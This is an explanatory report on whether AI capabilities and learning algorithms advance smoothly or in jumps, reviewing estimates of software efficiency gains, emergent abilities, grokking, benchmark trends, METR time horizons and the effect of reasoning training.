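Around 2018, AI Impacts found no convincing reason to think a large jump in AI was more likely than the base rate for all technologies, which it called "extremely low", though it considered the question open. It had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years by then. The finished investigation found 15 events that clearly caused such a jump, so "extremely low" now looks too strong. AI Impacts also said it would expect more jumps in AI if there had recently been a substantial one on a measure people were already trying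 to improve, but at the time it had not looked closely for one outside a few cases.

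## How fast language-model software has improved

The record of language-model results is much larger than that of the ImageNet contests, and several groups have used it to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given performance is falling. Most of their central estimates are between threefold and twentyfold a year, but the error bars in Epoch AI's review of these estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

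The simplest way to estimate a yearly rate is to choose a level of performance, find the model that had reached it with the least training compute by each date, and draw a line through those points. Few models qualify, so one unusual pair can distort the rate. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If compute requirements fell fivefold every month, they would fall about 240 million-fold in a year. The alternative is to fit one formula for performance, compute and date to many models at once. This uses more data, but the estimated rate will be wrong if the formula is wrong.

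Either way, the result is an average, and very different histories can have the same average. A threefold gain every year for nine years comes to nearly 20,000-fold, as do two sudden 140-fold gains with no other progress during those years.

### A scaling law with a date in it

The usual starting point is the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They collected results for 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023, on Wikipedia articles and an older collection of text called Penn Treebank. They then took the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues and let each parameter and each token become more valuable every year:

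L = E + a/(N e^(gt))^α + b/(D e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a starting date, and g and h are the yearly rates at which developers get more out of each parameter and token. Compute is about 6ND, so the compute needed for a given loss falls at the rate g + h and halves every ln 2/(g + h) years. Ho and colleagues' best estimate was a halving every eight months, or a 2.8-fold gain a year. The published version of their paper gives a 90 percent interval of about 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to gains of 64-fold down to 1.5-fold a year.

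Their figure of roughly 22,000-fold is an extrapolation. It covers only 2014 to 2023 because the earliest model with known training compute dates from 2014. Nine years at 7.5 months per halving, the median across all versions of the formula in the published paper, gives 14.4 halvings. The team never saw a gain of even 10,000-fold between actual models. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it contributed more than software did.

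Because g and h are constants, the formula produces a smooth curve even if progress was uneven. Ho and colleagues tested for a change of pace by letting the rate differ before and after a chosen year. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017, but only marginally faster with other cut-off years, and they warn that the test has little statistical power. The test could also show only a change in the rate of progress, not a sudden jump.

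They measured the Transformer's contribution separately. Assuming that it lowers the reducible loss by a fixed percentage, they estimated a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2-fold, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That equals nearly two years of progress at their average rate. Gundlach and colleagues, who let the gain grow with scale, estimated a far higher figure. The historical data cannot show which assumption is right, because versions of the formula with changing exponents predicted the results of other models about as well as the preferred version did.

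### Better developers and bigger training runs

The formula also assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good software. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this could bias the estimated rate of progress in either direction. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit will attribute some of the algorithms' improvements to the data, and software progress will look too slow. But a company with better algorithms may be able to beat its rivals with less data, which would make software progress look too fast.

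The error could be very large. The date affects the data term only through the product βh, so finding h means dividing by β. Ho and colleagues estimated β at about 0.04 from their historical models, but experiments that kept the algorithm fixed gave about 0.37. Using the experimental value would make h about nine times smaller. If the same correction applied to parameters, the halving time would rise from eight months to six years, and the 22,000-fold gain since 2014 would shrink to about threefold.

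Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and offers no corrected rate. The two values of β could differ for other reasons, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data. In Whitfill's simulations, which used the real dataset sizes and dates, a true rate of 45 percent a year was estimated as 16.5 percent when data and algorithm quality had a correlation of 0.5, and as 93 percent when the correlation was −0.5.

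Developers differ greatly in efficiency. In the HellaSwag comparison that a reader raised against Byrnes, Gopher, from 2021, was the most efficient of the three model families, and the other two were from 2023.

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, concedes that the criticism is potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. But a halving time of six years means a gain of only 12 percent a year, and direct comparisons between models suggest a much larger one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. From this and other GPT models, Ho calculates a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Better data and later stages of training may account for much of that, so the comparison is stronger evidence of fast progress in software overall than in learning algorithms.

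### Many benchmarks on one scale

Loss on a fixed text says little about whether a model can write a program or solve a physics problem. Benchmarks test such abilities, but models often reach the top of a benchmark within a year or two, which leaves no long series to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They gave each model a capability c, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s, and looked for the values that best fit this formula:

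score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The team set the zero point and the unit using WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, so the formula predicts a WinoGrande score of about 83 percent. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. Two models that took different tests can be compared if other models took both tests.

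To separate compute from software, the team assumed that capability follows c = k ln F + b, where F is training compute and b is the quality of the software. Models in the same family are built with the same method and data, so they share the same b, and the team could estimate k by comparing small and large models. It had enough data for three families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Using that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models at each date. Matching a year's rise through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute, so software progress was about sixfold a year.

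The answer depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Software gain per year | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

A low k means that extra compute adds little capability, so more of the improvement must come from better software. The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it, which is why the overall range runs from 1 to 50. The method also assumes k is the same for all models, which leaves out scale-dependent improvements that the team did not have enough data to test for.

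*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* searches for changes of pace and finds that the capability of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year on its scale until about April 2024, and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. This is weak evidence of a real break, because the same procedure falsely detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated histories without one. These growth rates also combine gains from compute with gains from software. But the scale could help spot a sudden advance, since in the simulations the procedure usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months.

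### Catching up with less compute

A much higher rate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. It measures catch-up progress using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores on the index, Scher simply drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least training compute, to trace how that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025.

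The results ranged from about twofold a year for a score of 50 to 30,000-fold for a score of 45. Scher gave more weight to scores with better data and ignored those of 50 and above. The weighted average, taken on a logarithmic scale, was 57-fold a year, which the title rounds to 60. The median was 16-fold. Leaving out the 30,000-fold result lowers the weighted average to about 25-fold.

That result shows how the method can go wrong. The first model in the data to score 45 was xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with perhaps a tenth as much. Training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. OpenAI's o1 had probably reached that level before either of them, with less compute than Grok 3, but it is missing from the data because OpenAI has not published its training compute.

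A reader objected that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model drove the whole result, since both are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with extra compute. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The reader then withdrew the claim, but still thought the rate was too high as a measure of algorithmic progress. Newer models have had more training aimed at benchmarks, and many also reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the computation from training to use.

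Scher expected the cost of matching a model to fall 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. The reader's forecast for the year to September 2026 was about 13-fold. The two therefore disagreed much less about how fast this cost falls than about what to call the decline. The median summarizes the data better than the average, because a single unusual model can move the average so much.

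Developers who are catching up can progress faster than those at the frontier because they know the goal is possible and can train on the outputs of a model that has already reached it.

### From GPT-2 to nanochat

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes lists known improvements and estimates how much they could add up to. He estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved at most tenfold since 2018: a factor of 3 from mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5 from five smaller changes, and 2 for everything he might have missed. He counts other advances separately. These include techniques that let models handle long texts without running out of memory, which he considers important but can't quantify, and engineering for particular chips, which can save a lot at first but is limited because no chip can do useful work more than 100 percent of the time.

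As a check he used nanochat, a small language model that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, designed to be cheap to train. It matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Karpathy estimates that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, using 32 chips for a week at $8 an hour each. Training nanochat costs $73, for three hours on eight newer chips. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, which is a halving every nine months. Byrnes guessed how this might divide up:

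| Source of the saving | Guess | Equivalent yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 times | 29 percent |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 times | 26 percent |
| Better engineering | 2.5 times | 14 percent |
| Better data | 8 times | 35 percent |

Only the first guess has independent support, from the trend in hardware prices. Byrnes chose the others to multiply to 600, so the exercise shows only that his account is possible. GPT-2 was also already a Transformer, so the comparison leaves out the largest known change of learning algorithm. And a model of GPT-2's size would gain little from any improvement that helps mainly at large scale.

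Still, the example shows that costs can fall quickly while learning algorithms improve slowly. Excluding the hardware saving, the 100-fold gain works out to a little under twofold a year, and Byrnes attributes a much smaller part of it to the learning algorithm.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a higher figure. In a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes, he guesses that better methods now improve efficiency about fourfold a year. He says leading companies regularly find improvements, which he calls compute multipliers. Many raise efficiency about 1.2-fold, some about twofold, and a very few about tenfold. One tenfold improvement has the same effect as nearly 13 of the 1.2-fold ones combined, so a few large discoveries could supply much of a company's total improvement even if its yearly rate were fairly steady.

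Byrnes finds the figure implausible. Fourfold a year for seven years would be about 16,000-fold, and even on a cautious reading he thinks Amodei must mean at least 3,000-fold. He suspects double counting. For example, a company's chips might do useful work 60 percent of the time. When the company buys more chips, coordinating them becomes harder, and the share falls to 40 percent until engineers bring it back to 60. The engineers have made training 1.5 times as efficient, but anyone who counts both that gain and the full growth in compute has counted their work twice. A reader supplied figures consistent with this explanation. Published training runs achieved 30 percent of the chips' maximum speed in 2019, 46 percent in 2022 and around 40 percent in 2024.

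Commenters replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the average since 2018. His own words support this reading, since he cites an estimate of 1.68-fold a year from 2020 and says progress has probably sped up significantly. If the rate had risen evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1.68-fold in 2020 to fourfold in 2025, the total improvement over those five years would be about 120-fold, compared with about 1,000-fold at a constant fourfold. The smaller total is much easier to reconcile with the known improvements. Byrnes accepts that the rate may have risen a little, but he expects the easiest discoveries to have come first.

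One commenter pointed to a public contest, running since May 2024, in which programmers try to train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Everyone uses the same dataset, so better data cannot explain the gains. The commenter notes that the improvement has been very uneven over time. Results from one small model are weak evidence about the largest ones, but they show the individual steps that a yearly average hides.

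### Better data or better algorithms

Anson Ho doubts that algorithms alone could have improved tenfold a year. In Epoch AI's review, he compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's algorithms would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are not very different. He points instead to the training data, which developers once took from barely filtered web pages. They now filter text heavily, pay experts to write more of it, and generate some with other models.

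Byrnes points out that carefully chosen educational text can help a model a great deal with exam questions while hardly improving its predictions on a fixed set of Wikipedia articles. Better data should therefore raise the rates based on benchmarks more than the rate that Ho and colleagues based on loss. This may be one reason the benchmark rates are higher. Another may be that the loss study left out the later stages of training.

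Distillation can cut training compute especially sharply. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the performance of the language model BERT with about 3 percent of the training compute, a gain of more than thirtyfold in catch-up progress. But DistilBERT learned from BERT, so training both models took slightly more compute than training BERT alone. Distillation can quickly reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but it helps developers much less in reaching an ability that no model has yet.

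The distinction between data and algorithms depends partly on definitions. A reader of Byrnes's essay gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that generated all its training games by playing against itself. Its data came from its algorithm, so crediting the two separately makes little sense. Problems with checkable answers also became much more valuable as training data once developers had a method for training models on them. The reader would therefore count much synthetic data as algorithmic progress.

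If learning algorithms improve by only 26 percent a year, as Byrnes guesses for nanochat, a new one that suddenly cut compute tenfold would equal about ten years of progress, roughly AI Impacts' threshold. At MIRI's median of 16-fold a year, it would equal only ten months. The slower trend is the right comparison for a researcher who wants to know whether learning algorithms advance in leaps. The faster trend matters more to a government that wants to know how soon many more groups could afford to train a dangerous model, because it includes every way in which training gets cheaper.

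## Whether a trained model's abilities grow smoothly

Training a model for longer, or training a larger one with the same algorithm, lowers loss along the smooth curves that Kaplan and colleagues found. But loss is an average over every kind of text, so a model can gain an ability suddenly without the average changing much.

Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model suddenly learns to add. The probability it gives to the right token rises from 1 percent to 90 percent, so the loss on those tokens falls by ln 90, or 4.5. The average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.00045, too little to notice in a model with a loss of about 2. If a model learned thousands of skills this way at different times, its average loss would still follow a smooth curve. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trace this idea to a 2023 hypothesis that scaling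 curves are smooth because they add up many separate steps.

### Tasks that only large models can do

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On the tasks they collected, small models did no better than chance over a wide range of sizes, and then a larger model did much better.

| Task | First model above chance | Parameters | Training compute |
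|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU exam questions, 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The two GPT-3 models in the table differ about 13-fold in training compute. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, the largest training runs would take about 1.6 years to grow that much. A rise in ability that looks abrupt on a graph of model sizes could therefore take more than a year.

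The word-meaning task shows that a model's failure can be mistaken for a limit of its learning algorithm. When GPT-3 failed at the task, its developers thought the architecture or the training objective might be responsible and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later succeeded without that change, using about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

Some training methods also helped only large models. One team found that training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at around 100 billion. Another team soon got the same method to work in smaller models with a different design. The scale at which an ability appears can therefore depend on the learning algorithm.

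### Scoring rules that hide gradual improvement

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that these jumps come mostly from the way researchers score the answers. An exact-match score gives credit only if every token is right. If each of L tokens is right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. For an answer of 20 tokens:

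| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1 percent |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12 percent |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36 percent |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82 percent |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the exact-match score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which the researchers acknowledge is not really true, but it roughly reproduces the shape of the published curves. Raising per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 removes nine out of ten errors. That may take a great deal of extra compute, so even the exact-match score may not rise quickly.

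Small test sets make a model's abilities appear to grow more abruptly than they do. A model that gets one answer in 1,000 right has about a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having four models from the GPT-3 family multiply 2-digit numbers and add 4-digit numbers. Exact-match scores jumped as model size increased. When the team scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

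They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported there involved either exact match or a multiple-choice score that gives full credit when the right option gets the highest probability and none otherwise. For the LaMDA family of models, the jumps disappeared when the team used the *Brier score*, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. The team also created jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

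This is strong evidence that many reported jumps do not reflect a sudden change in the model. However, the scores that improve smoothly are not always the ones that matter to users. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. Smooth scores are also little help in predicting when a model will become useful unless people know what score that requires. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss improved on six BIG-Bench tasks while the usual scores stayed near chance, but they couldn't use this to predict the scale at which those scores would rise.

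### Jumps that remain under smooth scoring

Some abilities still appear to change suddenly under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on MMLU and on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, at several points in training. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the right answer all began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level. The curves bend at that level rather than jump, but extrapolating from weaker models would still have missed the change. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer's team had allowed for some real discontinuities, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the question as contested.

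Chance may explain part of the disagreement. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They trained models of each size hundreds of times from different random starting values. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models doing well and others failing almost completely. As model size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually.

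Researchers usually train only one model at each size, so they can easily mistake a gradual rise in the chance of success for a jump. Suppose models of three increasing sizes have a 20, 50 and 80 percent chance of success. Someone who trains one model of each size has a 32 percent chance of seeing two failures followed by a success, which looks like a breakthrough at the largest size.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule had not created them. There was also a real threshold at three layers, where successful runs first appeared abruptly, although most runs succeeded only in larger networks.

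The evidence from larger models is less direct. To save compute, the team randomly reset the last layers of an existing model, Qwen2.5, instead of training from scratch. They then retrained 80 copies on news articles mixed with some questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When MMLU questions made up 10 percent of the mix, the copies with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One scored near zero because its models didn't give valid multiple-choice answers, while the other scored at least 25 percent, the level of random guessing. All the copies with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25 percent or higher. Much of this jump came from learning the answer format rather than the exam's subjects.

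### Sudden changes inside a training run

Researchers have also seen abilities appear suddenly as a single model trains. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer Transformer with about 400,000 parameters to do division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They trained it on half of all possible equations. The model got nearly all of those right within 1,000 training steps, apparently by memorizing them, but it showed little sign of solving the others until 100,000 steps and reached near-perfect accuracy on them only close to a million. This delayed success is called *grokking*. Counted in steps, though, the improvement was slow, since it took up most of the run.

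In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside such a model during the delay. They trained a one-layer Transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. By examining its parameters, they found that it had learned to represent numbers as rotations around a circle and add them by combining the rotations.

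Once they knew this method, they could track it separately from memorization. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the model only memorized. The rotation method then developed gradually until about pass 9,400, but accuracy on new pairs barely changed. Over the next 4,600 passes or so, the model lost its memorized answers, and its loss on new pairs fell suddenly. Training included *weight decay*, which pushes parameters towards zero. This favoured the rotation method because it needed smaller parameters.

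So the sudden jump in test results followed a long period of hidden progress. Nanda and colleagues could measure that progress only because they already knew the solution, and they still couldn't predict when the jump would come. Grokking also depends on limited data. When the team provided enough data, the delay between learning the training examples and solving new ones disappeared, although training and test losses both still fell sharply at some point.

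A sudden change also occurs in ordinary language models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied 34 Transformers, from small attention-only models to large language models (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). An *induction head* is a part of the attention mechanism that helps the model continue repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a text, the head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears.

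The team measured how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, which indicates how well the model uses earlier text. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change made a visible bump in the loss curve.

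One-layer models never went through this change, because induction heads normally need two layers. With an altered architecture in which one layer was enough, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their ability to use earlier text. For large models the evidence is only a correlation, in some cases based on as few as 15 points during training.

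More recent work finds similar jumps in other abilities. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The study covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models with 160 million parameters or more eventually succeeded, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models usually succeeded earlier, though the timing varied randomly between runs of the same size.

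In the runs that succeeded, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. For most of training, those copies were 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7 percent of the run. When the team inserted the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the copy from just before it, they recovered most of the improvement, so learning which parts of the text to attend to had been the main obstacle. Each test used a single example, but the researchers report that the findings also held with several examples.

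Models learn skills in a fairly regular order, though the timing may be random. Liu and colleagues followed 91 simple tasks during the training of nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models learned to copy text first, then to make simple changes to words, and much later to do multi-step arithmetic. The team ranked the tasks by when each model reached a fixed accuracy, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 between models. Models usually learned tasks that combined several skills after the skills they required. The team could also predict much of a combined task's learning curve from tasks that the model represented similarly internally. These tasks are much simpler than writing software or doing research, so it isn't clear whether the same approach could predict more important abilities.

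Users rarely see such changes, because companies usually release a model after training has finished. In large models, the change that Olsson and colleagues found happens in the first 1 or 2 percent of training. But these experiments are relevant to the replacement of learning algorithms, because they show that an algorithm's design affects when abilities appear. In one artificial task, Baherwani and colleagues nudged a Transformer's attention towards the correct pattern, and the model learned smoothly and almost at once. In the same task, another architecture, MLP-Mixer, was about ten times better than a Transformer at finding the pattern. If a similar advantage carried over to language, a new algorithm could give small models abilities that now require large ones, but a single artificial task is weak evidence that it would.

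### Trends across the best models

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* is a regularly updated version of a scale that Ho and colleagues built by combining many benchmarks. A straight line fits the best models' scores over time fairly well, with a rise of 0.55 units a year on the original scale, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The method doesn't use models' release dates or compute, so it doesn't force the scores to rise steadily.

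The index uses larger units. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4, from March 2023, a score of 125.8, and Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra gives that model 167 in September 2026. That is an average gain of about 12 points a year, but growth has been faster since the first reasoning models, and Epoch AI puts the recent rate at 14 to 15.

Averaging many abilities into one number makes the trend smoother. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a software benchmark than their overall scores implied, and worse on a benchmark that included images. A leap in programming alone would therefore raise the index by less than it raised programming ability.

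METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do without human help, measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is how long skilled people take to do it. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Horizons doubled about every 196 days when measured from 2019, but every 89 days when measured from 2024.

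A model with a one-hour horizon fails half of all one-hour tasks, which may make it unsuitable for work that needs to be reliable. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, or about a month of progress at the faster rate. The test also has too few long tasks, and in May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and the test could not reliably measure the size of any sudden jump beyond that point.

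Ho and colleagues found that a model with capability C on their original scale has a time horizon of roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58) minutes. This gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, close to METR's figures. By this formula, the time horizon grows exponentially when capability rises linearly. A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year, or doubles it about every four months.

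Both trends also reflect more training, better data and, in METR's tests, the tools around the model, so neither can show that learning algorithms improve smoothly. Suppose the combined gain from compute and algorithms is 15-fold in each of two years, coming entirely from more compute in the first year and entirely from a new algorithm in the second. The index would rise by about the same amount in both years, even though all the algorithmic progress came in one jump.

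A large enough jump would still stand out. At 15-fold a year, an algorithm that cut the compute needed for training by 99 percent would bring about 1.7 years of progress at once, or roughly 24 points on the index. But that assumes developers could use the algorithm in their largest training runs straight away. If they adopted it gradually, or if its advantage grew with scale, the gain could look like a few years of steady growth.

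## Reasoning training as a recent change of method

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first models made with reasoning training. The company had changed its learning algorithm without using much more training compute, and benchmark scores exist from before and after the change. The release is therefore a useful test of whether a new method makes performance jump.

### How the training works

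Developers begin with a *base model*, which has already learned to predict text in a stage called *pretraining*. They give it a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a maths question or a programming task, and the model writes several attempts, each a chain of working followed by an answer. A program compares the answer with the known solution, or runs the code on tests, and scores each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. The optimizer then changes the parameters to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. The updated model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

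A common version called GRPO compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, before a final rescaling. If all eight fail, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Only the final answer counts, so nobody has to grade the working. The trained model can also spend longer on a hard problem, so part of its improvement comes from extra computation each time someone uses it.

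Reasoning training mainly changed the training objective. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting existing text, while reasoning training rewards it for solving problems. The rules for scaling up also changed, because developers now have to divide compute between the two stages. They kept the Transformer, pretraining and the practice of adjusting parameters in small steps. Even the new stage relied on old ideas. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 1992 on the family of methods that reasoning training belongs to, and one of the stage's standard algorithms dates from 2017. Because reasoning training was added to the existing learning algorithm, it is weak evidence about a complete replacement of the kind Byrnes expects.

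### The size of the step

Before o1-preview was released, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 130.0, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, o1-preview scores 135.8 and o1-mini 136.6. The best score had risen 3.8 points in the 1.27 years between GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 3.0 points a year. At that rate, o1-preview's 5.8-point gain would have taken 1.9 years. It took 12 weeks, which put o1-preview about 1.7 years ahead of the earlier trend.

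Other estimates of the earlier rate give a much smaller jump:

| Earlier rate of progress | Jump to o1-preview | Jump to o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 points a year (GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 6 points a year (trend for models without reasoning training) | 0.7 years | 0.9 years |
| 8.3 points a year (older estimate for the period before April 2024) | 0.5 years | 0.6 years |

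The first rate is probably too low. GPT-4 was about three points above the trend for models without reasoning training, so a line that starts from its score is too flat. Half a year to a year is a better estimate of the jump. Comparing the trends for models with and without reasoning training, which depends less on any single model, shows a gap of 4.7 points on the day of the release, or roughly nine months of the earlier trend.

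The scores are also noisy. The 90 percent interval for o1-preview runs from 132.2 to 139.3, so at 6 points a year the jump could equal about 0.1 to 1.3 years of progress. Six weeks after o1-preview's release, Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.3 without reasoning training, only 1.5 points lower.

The full version of o1 was stronger evidence of a break in the trend. It scored 142.7 in December 2024, 12.7 points above the best score in June. At the trend rate of 6 points a year, that rise would have taken 2.1 years instead of half a year, so progress was about 1.6 years ahead of the trend. But this larger gain came over two releases three months apart.

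METR's time horizons show no jump. In an early version of its test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024. METR estimated at the time that the best horizon doubled every seven months, which would have brought it to about 25 minutes by mid-September and 34 by mid-December. The actual figures were 22 minutes for o1-preview and 39 for o1. The updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30 minutes in October, longer than o1-preview.

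### When progress sped up

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Its capabilities index rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it. The 90 percent interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which is entirely before the first reasoning models. Something other than reasoning training therefore seems to have already sped up progress.

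However, the method alone could produce such an early date. It fits two straight lines that have to meet, so it cannot represent a jump. If scores jumped in September and then grew faster, the best-fitting lines would meet before September. For example, the newer, separate trends for models with and without reasoning training cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards, seven months before any reasoning model existed.

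One entry in the data may also have contributed. The older table lists one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The newer table lists the May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. If the older table listed the September version's score under the May date, the acceleration would have appeared to start earlier than it did.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results from earlier ones. Two independent lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on the index, METR's time horizons and a set of maths benchmarks. They showed a single jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several smooth curves that bend upwards also predicted well, so the comparison doesn't rule out a gradual acceleration.

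A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models unusual machine-learning tasks, with only five chances to submit working code and no outside tools. The difference may arise because reasoning training has concentrated on other kinds of problem, but WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of maths and programming, where computers can easily check answers, so the acceleration may be weaker in other kinds of work.

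### A gain of about ten times

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, they fitted a curve of benchmark scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's earlier models. They used the curve to estimate the compute that o1's score would require, then divided it by GPT-4o's to get a ratio called the compute-equivalent gain. On GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, the gain was about ninefold. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, their central estimate was about tenfold, within a range from 1 to 100. Reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to the training compute.

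A tenfold gain from one change does not fit the view that learning algorithms improve only in small steps. But at the frontier's recent pace, a tenfold gain equals only about ten months of progress, close to the nine months that separate the two trends on the index. The agreement is only rough, because existing estimates of yearly software progress don't fully include gains from the later stages of training.

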